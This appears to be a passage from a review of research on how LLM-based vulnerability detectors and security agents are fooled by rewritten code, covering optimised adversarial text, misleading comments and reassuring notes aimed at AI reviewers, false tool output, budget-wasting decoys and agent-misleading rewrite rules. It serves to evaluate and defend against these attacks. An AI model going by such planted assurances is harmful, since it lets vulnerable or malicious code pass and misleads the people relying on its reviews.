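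The virtualisation figure is less reliable than it looks because GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites, and the description of the set-up doesn't mention compiling or testing them. To virtualise an average C file in this study, GPT-4o had to translate about 256 lines into an invented instruction set and write a working interpreter for it. If it left out part of the program, it may have removed the flaw too. DeepSeek-V3's results are consistent with this. Virtualisation reduced its detection rate from 17% to 1% on C files, but only from 83% to 80% on Solidity programs, which average 35 lines. Li and colleagues were also surprised to find that models failed more often when a rewrite made the code simpler. They suggest that simplifying removes clues the models rely on, but rewrites that dropped code would produce the same pattern.

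The study's result also depends on what counts as a detection. When the team counted any alarm, whatever type of vulnerability the model named, rewriting rarely lowered the detection rate and often raised it. Renaming alone raised the alarm rate of Qwen2.5-14B on C files from 39% to 80%. This matters for a release gate, which may block a change on any alarm. But every file in the study was vulnerable, so the gain may only mean that the model flags strange-looking code, whether or not it is vulnerable.

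The study's findings on model size conflict and don't support a minimum safe size. Its discussion describes a boundary at 8 billion parameters, below which models are much more fragile and above which extra size adds little. But only two of the models are known to be below that boundary, both of them 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The paper also reports that larger models and models trained to reason were often less stable than smaller ones. This is partly because it counts losses as a share of all attempts, so a model that finds more vulnerabilities can lose more.

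### Fine-tuning with and without reasoning

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what language models learn when they are trained on labelled examples to detect vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. One version of the training taught a model to give only a verdict. The other also taught it to write out its reasoning, using examples that a stronger model had written after being given the correct answer. The researchers then applied seven edits, similar to those of Risse and Böhme, to the test functions.

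Models trained without reasoning lost between 3.86 and 7.21 points on the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Most models trained with reasoning lost no more than 1.12 points, and one gained 0.91.

Reasoning therefore seems to make a detector more robust, but these detectors were also weaker before any rewrite. After training with reasoning on vulnerable functions and their patches, Qwen3-8B flagged 49.3% of the vulnerable functions in the test and 43.0% of the patched ones. A detector this close to guessing is already so inaccurate that a rewrite can't lower its accuracy much. Huang and colleagues similarly caution that in another of their measurements, low recall could hide a weakness that the reasoning models still have.

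Models trained on a different mix, in which the harmless examples were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, did even worse on the patched functions. Without reasoning, these models flagged about 97% of vulnerable functions and 94% to 95% of patched ones. With reasoning, they flagged between 40% and 65% of the patched functions, which Huang and colleagues count as a clear improvement. But recall, the share of vulnerable functions flagged, fell almost as far, so reasoning mostly made the models flag fewer functions of both kinds. The gap between the rates for vulnerable and patched functions, which measures how well a model distinguishes them, was 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points without reasoning and 3.3 to 5.9 with it.

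The 97% may reflect memorisation. The same models caught only 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions when the harmless half of the test consisted of unrelated functions. Huang and colleagues built both datasets around the same vulnerable functions so that only the harmless half would differ. But a model that reads one function at a time, with its randomness turned off, cannot score 84% and 97% on identical functions, so the two test sets must contain different vulnerable functions. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the paired test had already appeared in these models' training data. The models may then have flagged the patched versions because they closely resembled functions memorised as vulnerable, which is still a failure but a different one from misjudging unfamiliar code.

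### Are the detectors taking shortcuts?

The usual explanation for these failures is shortcut learning, in which a detector learns to rely on a feature that correlates with the label "vulnerable" in its training data but is not part of the flaw. The feature could be the names in the code, its layout or the function's purpose. For example, if most of the vulnerable functions in a training set decode video and most of the harmless ones write log messages, a detector can score well by recognising video code.

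There is little evidence that small fine-tuned detectors rely heavily on names. Risse and Böhme's models lost about one point after renaming. In the study of swapped branches, Li and colleagues also replaced every variable name and text string with a neutral label, and balanced accuracy fell by only 1%. The detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws, so the names had made them more likely to label code vulnerable, whether or not it was. Among the larger models, the effect of names varied with the code. After renaming, DeepSeek-V3's detection rate fell from 29% to 17% on C++ but rose from 24% to 28% on Python.

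Changes in layout alone can lower some detectors' performance. PDBERT, the best of the small models in the study of swapped branches, lost about 6.9% when the researchers removed the line breaks it had seen in training. Other detectors may be unaffected only because their software strips out spaces and line breaks before the model receives the code. In that case, their stable performance would not show that the models had learned to ignore layout.

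Reliance on topic, meaning what a function is for, best explains the results on repaired code. A repair seldom changes the topic, so a detector that relies on it classifies the vulnerable and repaired versions the same way, as the models of Huang and colleagues nearly did. But reliance on topic can't explain why rewrites make detectors perform worse. Swapping two branches doesn't change the topic either, so a detector that relied on topic alone would resist almost every rewrite. Huang and colleagues attribute both the failure to recognise repairs and the failure under rewrites to one condition, which they call the "Semantic Trap", but a single shortcut is unlikely to produce both.

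A detector that takes no shortcuts might still do worse on rewritten code because it looks for the flaw in the right way but loses track of it. Li and colleagues offer roughly this explanation for the damage from swapped branches: the edit moves related statements further apart, and the model can no longer connect them. Huang and colleagues had another language model classify the mistakes in the models' written reasoning. In one setting, it attributed 32% of a model's false alarms to misreading the order in which code runs. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its verdict, but these mistakes look like poor reading rather than a habit of judging by names or topic.

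Some detectors may miss a flaw because it lies beyond the part of the code they process. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, which appear in both the 2023 and the 2025 experiments, accept at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and their software cuts off the rest. Li and colleagues examined 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and found that in 27% of them the part within this limit was identical, so no such model could tell the two versions apart. An edit that adds text or moves a block can also push a flaw past the limit.

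Rewriting sometimes improves detection. In the obfuscation study by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B found 8% of the vulnerabilities in the original C files, 17% after renaming, 23% after comment removal and 28% after the removal of formatting. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of misleading clues, which would fit the view that detectors rely on shortcuts. If that were the only cause, the gains should depend on which clue was removed, but these three edits remove quite different clues and all raised the detection rate. GPT-4o wrote out the whole file again for each edit and may have tidied or shortened the code, which could also have contributed to the gains.

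Borderline verdicts are another source of gains, because any change to the text can flip them, even one unrelated to security. These flips can go either way, so rewriting produces losses as well as gains, as it did in all four languages. The researchers ran the models with almost no randomness, which makes an answer repeatable but doesn't show how close it was to flipping. Testing several harmless variants of each file, all of the same kind, would help to separate the effect of a real clue from a chance flip.

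Results that don't change under rewriting are also hard to interpret. A detector might be stable because it has found the flaw, because it relies on a feature the rewrite didn't change, or because it is hardly better than guessing. UniXcoder's results barely changed under the four 2025 edits, but in the earlier experiments it scored 41.4% on functions paired with their repaired versions.

Among rewrites, the strongest sign of a shortcut probably comes from Risse and Böhme's edit, which pastes code from the training set into a comment. The edit keeps the statements in order and removes no names, so a detector that was tracing the flaw should do as well as before. Accuracy still fell by up to 11.5 points. Unless the comment pushed the flaw past the detector's input length limit, the likeliest reason is that the detector recognised the pasted code and based its prediction on it.

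## What happens when the rewrite is chosen to fool the detector?

An attacker would look for rewrites that fool the detector, unlike the researchers in the previous section. Sun and colleagues tested six LLM detectors this way, using 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets. They optimised short pieces of text until the text tended to make an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, call vulnerable functions harmless. They then made five rewrites of each function by placing the text where it cannot affect execution: in a comment, in a branch that never runs, in a variable name, or in one of two kinds of inactive preprocessor line (an instruction that a C compiler handles before compiling the rest). For each kind of rewrite, they used the same text on every function and detector.

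| Detector | Recall | Attack success, any of the five | Complete resistance | Worst-case recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 87.7% | 12.3% | 12.2% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 36.2% |
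| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 41.2% | 54.4% |

Five of the six detectors lost at least 87% of their correct verdicts to one rewrite or another, and GPT-5-mini lost 44%. Newer models have since replaced all six. The four open models and the tested version of GPT-4o date from 2024, and the tested version of GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025, so the table covers models that few people would now choose for a new product.

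Averaging over the rewrites hides most of the damage. StarCoder2 and GPT-5-mini each lost an average of about 19% of their correct verdicts per rewrite, but an attacker who can try all five rewrites defeats StarCoder2 twice as often as GPT-5-mini. StarCoder2 lost 86.8% of its correct verdicts to one of the preprocessor rewrites and no more than 4% to any of the other four, while GPT-5-mini lost between 10.6% and 28.1% to each.

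Recall on unmodified code also doesn't predict resistance to these rewrites. StarCoder2 had the highest recall in the table, more than twice GPT-4o's, but their complete resistance was almost the same. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI tools for code, ran its own tests on six language models and an older fine-tuned model. It also found that robustness varied widely and had no clear relation to performance on unmodified code.

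### Random text and optimised text

Sun and colleagues tested whether strange text alone would confuse the detector by filling the comment with random text of the same length. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the random text flipped 13.2% of the correct verdicts, while the optimised text flipped 91.5%. The attacker's choice of text therefore matters a great deal, and a tester who tried only random text would have rated this detector as fairly robust to added comments.

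Optimising new names on one model did little to fool another. Random names flipped between 7% and 30% of verdicts, depending on the model. Names optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B flipped between 1% and 35%, with less than 5% flipped on StarCoder2 and CodeAstra. Optimising the names on the detector itself worked much better. When Sun and colleagues did this, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 85.4% on CodeAstra and from 26.9% to 92.6% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

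Individual figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Sun and colleagues repeated the optimisation only for renaming, on three detectors with three different sets of sample functions, and the standard deviations ranged from 7 to 11 percentage points. Most other figures come from a single run. The five weak detectors would still be weak if their figures were off by ten points, but an error of that size could change how the rewrites rank on a given model.

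### Does it help to keep the detector private?

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are closed models, so Sun and colleagues could not use their weights. Instead, they submitted code containing the text they had already found, and GPT-4o cleared 87% of the functions it had previously flagged. An attacker who works this way does all the searching on their own computer, where the detector's owner cannot see it.

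Keeping a detector's weights private weakens some attacks, and the renaming results show how large the effect can be. But the effect was small when the attacker could choose among five rewrites. On CodeAstra, complete resistance was 5% with text optimised elsewhere and 0.12% (4 of the 3,454 functions it had originally caught) with text optimised on CodeAstra itself. Text optimised on the target didn't always work better. On Llama, one of the preprocessor rewrites succeeded 96% of the time with text optimised elsewhere and 65% with text optimised on Llama.

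GPT-5-mini may resist the rewrites well, or the attack text may have come from a model whose attacks transfer poorly to it. Sun and colleagues tested this with names optimised against the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which raised the attack success rate for renaming only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They take this as a sign that the resistance is genuine. This evidence is weak, because both source models belong to the same family and renaming was generally the rewrite that transferred worst. CodeAstra also seemed resistant to names optimised against another model until the researchers optimised names against it directly. The 56% is therefore best read as an upper limit on GPT-5-mini's resistance, even to these five kinds of rewrite.

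Much of the optimised text in these attacks looks unnatural, especially as a variable name, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a style checker or naming policy might catch it. Their results apply to a gate with no such check and no human reviewer.

### Flagging nearly everything

GPT-5-mini also flagged 54.4% of the study's 500 harmless functions as vulnerable. A detector that flags code this readily can look robust, because a rewrite has to change its assessment a lot before it labels the code harmless. This tendency may explain some of GPT-5-mini's advantage over GPT-4o, which flagged 36.2% of the harmless functions. To find out how much, a tester would have to adjust both detectors to the same false positive rate and attack them again.

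The leaning can't be the whole explanation, since CodeAstra flagged even more harmless code and lost almost all its detections under attack. Even before any attack, CodeAstra's verdicts didn't separate vulnerable code from harmless code, as it flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the harmless ones. Among the five detectors with a known false positive rate, GPT-5-mini had the widest gap between the two rates, at 19 points. StarCoder2 flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions, but its missing false positive rate is a serious omission because a detector that called nearly all code vulnerable would have the same recall.

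### A release gate under attack

Suppose a company uses GPT-5-mini as a release gate that blocks every function it flags, and 400 of every 1,000 functions submitted are vulnerable. With a recall of 73.6%, the gate lets through 106 of the vulnerable functions. With a false positive rate of 54%, it lets through 276 of the 600 harmless ones. If whoever submits the vulnerable functions picks the most effective of the five rewrites for each, recall falls to 41.2% and 235 of them pass.

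| | Vulnerable functions passed | Harmless functions passed | Share of passed code that is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Gate, no rewriting | 106 | 276 | 28% |
| Gate, vulnerable code rewritten | 235 | 276 | 46% |

Under attack, code that passes the gate is more likely to be vulnerable than the code submitted to it. In this sense the gate is worse than having no gate, particularly if developers review approved code less carefully. It still blocks 165 vulnerable functions, but it also blocks 324 harmless ones. Blocking the same number of functions at random would stop about 196 vulnerable ones.

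The 40% is an assumption, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on it. Whenever recall is lower than the false positive rate, vulnerable code is more likely to pass than harmless code, so it makes up a larger share of the passed functions than of the submitted ones. If 1% of the submitted functions were vulnerable, the share among passed functions would be about 0.6% without rewriting and 1.3% with it. All five detectors with a known false positive rate have a worst-case recall below that rate.

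The calculation assumes that only vulnerable code is rewritten. Sun and colleagues added the same text to harmless functions and found that every function a detector had cleared stayed cleared. They read this as evidence that the attack is targeted. But text that pushes any code towards "harmless" would have the same effect, and the check doesn't show how many false alarms the text would remove. If everyone's code contained the text and false alarms disappeared at the same rate as correct alarms, the gate would pass 419 harmless functions instead of 276, and 36% of the passed code would be vulnerable, which is slightly better than having no gate.

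The effect also depends on how many of the vulnerable functions come from attackers, since most flaws are honest mistakes that nobody tries to hide. If attackers wrote one in ten of the vulnerable functions, the vulnerable share of the passed code would rise only from 28% to 30%. Even this small rise matters to the company, because somebody intends to exploit the attackers' functions.

To choose the best rewrite for each function, an attacker needs feedback, which they get every time a gate blocks or passes a change. Even without it, an attacker could apply the single rewrite that worked best against GPT-5-mini to all the vulnerable functions. That would lower recall to about 53%, and 41% of the passed code would be vulnerable.

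### Searching with scores or verdicts alone

Some attackers use their knowledge of what a detector looks for instead of optimisation. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga (2025) applied a fixed set of rewrites to 42 vulnerable Python samples, including changes to names and text that might reveal the flaw. Recall fell from 80.8% to 59.6% on one small neural detector and from 91.3% to 40.3% on another. The paper emphasises larger drops in accuracy, but every rewritten sample was vulnerable, so recall is the fairer comparison.

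Other researchers automate the trial and error with black-box methods, in which the attacker sees only what the detector returns. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the detector returns a confidence score along with its verdict. Its program keeps a population of rewritten versions, alternates between renaming and structural changes, and searches for the versions that lower the detector's confidence most. It fooled three detectors between 75% and 97% of the time, on average about 26 percentage points more often than methods that used only renaming or only dead code.

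All three detectors were built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5, small models from 2020 and 2021 that have long been superseded. The search's stated goal was to cause any wrong verdict, so some successes may be harmless functions that the detector began to flag. The results are better evidence for the benefit of combining kinds of rewrite than for the risk to a present-day product.

Many products return only a label, without a confidence score. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shield broken*, designed a search for such products that uses labels alone to estimate which statements most affect the detector's output. It succeeded 49.0% of the time against LineVul, an older fine-tuned detector. In their comparison, DIP, an earlier method that inserts dead code, succeeded about 20% of the time. Yang and colleagues had found that DIP succeeded 49% to 75% of the time on their detectors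 when confidence scores were available. The detectors and data differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that a label alone gives an attacker less information. Jiang and colleagues also tested their search on language models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4, which have since been superseded, and report that it clearly outperformed earlier label-only methods.

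### Misleading comments

An attacker could also try plain language, such as a comment falsely claiming that a security team has approved the code. This requires no search or knowledge of the model, and it might also fool a human reader.

The best evidence that such rewrites rarely fool the detector comes from *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and gave them to eight models with and without false assurances in the comments. The five commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 89% to 96% of the flaws without comments and 92% to 94% with the misleading ones. The three open models found 53% to 72% without comments and 58% to 72% with them. None of the differences was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, with invented review records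 or citations of real security standards, were no better at fooling the models on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them.

The misleading comments had little effect on the five commercial models, which missed between 1% and 7% of the flaws they had caught before. These models include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are newer than any that Sun and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 of the 72 flaws it had caught, an attack success rate of 17%, but it also caught 11 it had missed. These nearly equal changes in both directions look like chance, especially as each model reviewed each version only once, with some randomness switched on, so an attacker might have done as well by resubmitting the original code.

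Thornton's test could have overlooked a modest effect, though. Even if the comments had caused five new misses among the 100 programs and no new detections, the result would have fallen short of the usual threshold for significance. The scoring also favoured the models slightly. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the type of flaw, so a model that repeated the comment's denial of that flaw could get credit for finding it. Thornton argues that any such bias cancels out because both versions were scored the same way, but only the version with the misleading comment contained a denial to repeat. In a check of 14 answers to the elaborate comments, one had been wrongly credited for this reason. Because every program was vulnerable, the study also has no false positive rate and can't rule out that some of the models flag most code.

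Attackers already use this approach on real systems. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a script on its servers with thousands of lines of reassuring notes addressed to AI reviewers. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven unnamed models on 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, with similar notes added. On one of the cheaper models, 20 or fewer notes reduced the detection rate from 90% to 67%. Most of the flagship models resisted the notes, and very large numbers of notes tended to make models more likely to flag the scripts. One flagship model's detection rate rose from 67% to 76%.

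Cloudflare also reports that the notes worked best when they made up a tiny part of the file, where average detection fell from 67% to 53%. This drop may be mostly due to file size, since the notes make up a tiny part of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most of the malicious scripts in the largest files anyway.

False assurances seem more effective when they appear to come from a tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes presented as the output of a static analyser. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false notes about the same operations. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, most of them released in 2026, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max. The detection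 rates of four of the seven fell by 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms had no such effect. When a note wrongly described a check as missing from a repaired function, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao attribute this to the alarm prompting the model to look for the check, which it then finds, whereas an assurance doesn't prompt a search. Some models, such as Qwen-Plus, found at least 87% of the vulnerable functions regardless of the notes. Qwen-Plus was stable partly because it flags most functions, and it cleared only 31% of the repaired ones when the notes were true.

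Thornton had also tested deepseek-chat, which found slightly more flaws with misleading comments than without. The two studies may have used different versions of the model under that name, but their tasks also differed. Thornton used short programs with flaws that ordinary static analysers can detect, while Liu and Gao used functions from real projects. A model that recognises a flaw immediately has less reason to rely on comments about it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied what they told the models about its author, the task and earlier analyses. They likewise found that models were easier to influence on flaws that require reasoning than on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Models also often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw, so a rise in detections after a security-themed comment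 does not necessarily mean that the model has analysed the code better.

Thornton wrote the misleading comments once and never revised them in response to the models' answers. According to Liu and Gao's review of related work, Alexopoulos and colleagues did revise their misleading text, which they put in pull request descriptions instead of code comments. Blunt, ready-made descriptions could backfire by arousing suspicion, but repeatedly refined ones hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review systems in production use.

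## Do agents that search and run the code resist better?

Detection agents have an advantage over the detectors described so far because they can run a program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one to look for unknown vulnerabilities. The team put a project and its source code in a container without internet access, started the coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Mythos Preview, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The agent typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated these steps as needed. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described the flaw and supplied an exploit. The team ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the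 files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

Testing guesses this way prevents most false alarms about memory errors. A sanitizer adds checks to a program that stop it with an error report when it misuses memory, so nobody has to rely on the agent's opinion. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

Testing does less to prevent missed flaws. A run without a crash proves little, because a rewrite may have led the agent to try the wrong input or look at the wrong function.

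Agents also don't have time to test every guess. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In an average run, the agent formed 32 guesses, began testing 24 and abandoned 63% of those tests, so it finished about nine. Testing took up 73.8% of the time, and testing a guess took 11 times as long as forming one. A rewrite can therefore hide a flaw just by making other code look more worth testing.

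### Ordinary edits and frontier agents

Zhu and colleagues first noticed the problem in the histories of real projects. They took versions in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had found a known vulnerability. They used a proof-of-concept input to confirm that the versions just before and after had the same flaw, then gave those versions to the agent. Its success varied widely from one version to the next. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, a programmer had moved the data-copying and data-sending code into a helper function in a separate file. The agent found the flaw in the version before this change, but in the version after it, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

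These comparisons are slightly biased against the neighbouring versions. The researchers started from attempts that had succeeded, and an agent that solves a task only some of the time will tend to do worse on its next attempt, even if the code stays the same.

The main experiment avoids much of this problem by remeasuring success on the original code. Zhu and colleagues used a coding agent that did not know where the flaw was to apply 21 common development edits, one at a time. Eleven of the edits changed the code's structure, six made it more robust, for instance by adding checks, and four were meant to make it faster. Nine pairings of a model with agent software then attempted each version, normally three times, without a description of the flaw.

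| Model and agent software | Success on original code | Mean success after one edit | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% | 39.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 22% | 55.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30% | 17% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% | 33.9% |
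| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 12% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% | 38.0% |
| Mean | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40.0% |

Stronger agents were not more robust to the edits. Claude Mythos 5.2 lost the largest share of its successes, while Claude Sonnet 5, one of the weakest on the original code, lost the smallest. The agent software mattered about as much as the edits. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on edited code in Codex than on the original code in Claude Code.

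Zhu and colleagues also tried six textbook obfuscations, such as removing comments and inserting dead code, which lowered mean success only to 26.9%. But that average combines several mild rewrites with two strong ones, renaming and turning loops into recursive functions. Renaming alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 63.3% to 30.0%, below its 36.8% average for the ordinary edits. However, an agent that knows about the renaming can largely undo it. The language model that chose the new names often picked misleading ones, and renaming by a fixed rule lowered success less.

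Ordinary edits did more damage when combined. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate averaged 34.4% with one of three common edits, 26.7% with two and 20.0% with all three. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 26.7% to 16.7% when two edits were combined, although separately one barely hurt it and the other helped. The effects of textbook rewrites did not add up in this way. Removing comments, renaming and adding dead code together left GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.3%, no worse than renaming alone.

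The main experiment probably used only about ten tasks. Almost all the success rates on the original code are multiples of one-thirtieth, as three attempts at each of ten tasks would produce. With thirty runs, a difference of 3.3 points would be a single run. The edits lowered the average success of all nine pairings, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But every pairing attempted the same tasks, so this is evidence that the result holds for other agents but doesn't show whether it holds for other programs.

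The researchers also kept only tasks whose original versions GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved within 20 minutes at a high reasoning setting, which gives those versions an advantage. To check whether this explained the effect, they repeated the experiment with three pairings on eight randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 20.8% to 9.8%, and Claude Opus 5 from 8.3% to 2.6%. Task selection therefore does not explain the effect, but eighteen tasks are too few to say how large it would be elsewhere.

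### Wrong answers and unfinished searches

Under their instructions, the agents in this study could read the source but not build or run the project, so they had to submit an input without knowing whether it worked. The study tests how well agents search and read, but it cannot show how much running the code would have helped.

The tasks came from the CyberGym benchmark, which normally allows such tests. In the main setting of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a description of the flaw and a working copy of the vulnerable program. It can submit an input, see how the program responds and try again. According to Tian and colleagues, Claude Code with GLM-5.3 solves 84.5% of CyberGym's tasks. The same pairing solved 10% of Zhu and colleagues' original tasks, which should have been easier than average. Withholding the description and the ability to test probably lowered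 this agent's success rate far more than any of the edits did.

The restriction also affects the study's main finding about how agents fail. Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on edited versions of six tasks that it had solved in their original form. In 20% of them the agent ran out of budget. In the other 80% it stopped with budget left, after writing an input that triggered nothing. The failed runs used about 7,100 output tokens, compared with 8,700 for the successful ones. An agent that could run the program would have seen that its input didn't work and could have kept looking.

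A larger budget somewhat reduced the effect of the edits. At the standard budget of $2 per task, six of the most damaging edits lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by about 33 percentage points compared with the original code. At $8, the gap was about 20 points, though success on the edited code had stopped rising at $4. More reasoning helped less. Going from no reasoning to a high setting raised success on the original code from 20.0% to 63.3%, but the agent did not solve more than 33.2% of the edited tasks at any setting.

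It is not clear what makes edited code harder for the agent. Size is not the main reason, since some of the most damaging edits changed only a few hundred lines and some milder ones changed thousands. Added complexity is not the full explanation either, because the agent also performed worse when Zhu and colleagues applied four of the edits in reverse, for example by moving shared helper functions back into the places that call them. Memorisation could explain this, since all the original code is public and a model that had partly memorised it would be affected by changes in either direction. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of memorisation on CyberGym, but they tested models from 2025. Some edits may also have made a flaw harder to reach.

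Agents that can run code fail differently. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 16 short Python security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must recover a secret text, called a flag, and may run any code.

| Version of the puzzle | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
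| Comments added | 97.0% |
| Unused conditionals added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Unused loops added | 88.5% |
| All four additions combined | 64.0% |
| Names replaced, then all four additions | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation, with compressed code | 28.4% |

Changes to names and comments hardly affected these agents. On versions that combined the additions, the agents used nearly twice as many tools as on the originals, mostly to search the file for important passages and to run code. Across all versions, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags.

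In three of the puzzles, an agent can get the flag by running the supplied program, entering at most a password or some other input. The agents solved these almost every time, even under heavy obfuscation, and often without trying to understand the code. When the program's behaviour alone reveals the answer, rewriting the code gives no protection. Few vulnerability searches are like this, because the agent first has to work out which input to try.

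The puzzles are much easier than finding a flaw in a large project, and a flag is easy to recognise, so the contrast with Zhu and colleagues' results is only suggestive. It still matters for a release gate, because a gate that receives only "no vulnerability found" cannot distinguish a wrong conclusion from an unfinished search. The agent's software can detect when the budget has run out, so the gate could refuse to clear a change in that case, as GitHub's merge rules already do when a required scan has not finished. The gate gets no such warning when an agent stops early with a wrong conclusion.

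### Wasting the agent's effort

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks meant to use up an agent's budget. They added five decoys to each of 70 codebases drawn from 33 open-source projects. A decoy is code that looks vulnerable but whose dangerous part can never run, so it belongs to the same class of rewrite as dead code. An agent cannot easily prove from the source that a decoy is harmless, though the person who inserted it can.

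Five models (Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3) each searched the code in Claude Code for up to three hours. They could build and run the programs and have a server check their inputs, but they still confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities when the decoys were present. The decoys took up 31% to 52% of the text the models generated, and the models that devoted the most text to decoys had the largest drops in confirmed vulnerabilities.

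Adding harmless code that didn't look vulnerable had much less effect, even though Qwen3.8-Flash spent more tokens on it than on some weaker kinds of decoy. Extra reading seems to do an agent little harm. An agent finds fewer real vulnerabilities when it comes across a possible vulnerability that it can neither confirm nor rule out. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash correctly identified the code as a possible decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a crash.

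Telling Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys reduced the loss from 60.4% to 37.2%. The 37.2% loss is measured against an agent that received the same warning but examined code without decoys. That agent also found fewer vulnerabilities than usual, because the warning made it doubt some real flaws.

### Rewrites designed to mislead agents

The JavaScript study by Tian and colleagues (November 2026) is the strongest test of agents that can run code. The agents worked in a sandbox, where they could use any tool except web search, and had to report every vulnerability they found. The 40 applications averaged about 37,000 lines, and each contained one known flaw. All the flaws became public after the models' release, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

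The researchers used 40 other programs to search for rewrites that misled one agent, Claude Code running GLM-5.3. They turned the successful rewrites into reusable rules and applied these to the test applications without using the locations of the flaws. The rules fall into four classes: making the path of data harder to trace, adding code whose apparent security purpose differs from its effect, changing the context that an agent relies on, and adding complexity. All 40 proof-of-concept inputs still worked on the rewritten applications, so the missed flaws were still there.

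| Agent and model | Recall before | Recall after | Known flaws lost | Precision before | Precision after | Cost compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% | 30.0% | 52.0% | 82.5% | 58.8% | 1.2 times |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 78.0% | 49.3% | 2.4 times |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 27.5% | 60.7% | 38.0% | 32.3% | 2.0 times |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 2.7 times |

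The researchers developed the rules against Claude Code running GLM-5.3, but the rules also hid more than half of the detectable flaws from all four agents in the test. None of these agents used that combination of software and model, and three used models from other companies. The rules worked about equally well on kinds of vulnerability that were absent from the search. A rough translation of some rules into Python reduced Codex's recall on ten programs from 70% to 40%. Keeping an agent private would therefore offer little protection against someone who can experiment on a similar one.

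The agents also raised more false alarms, and precision fell for all four. A person relying on their reports would miss more flaws and waste more time checking false alarms.

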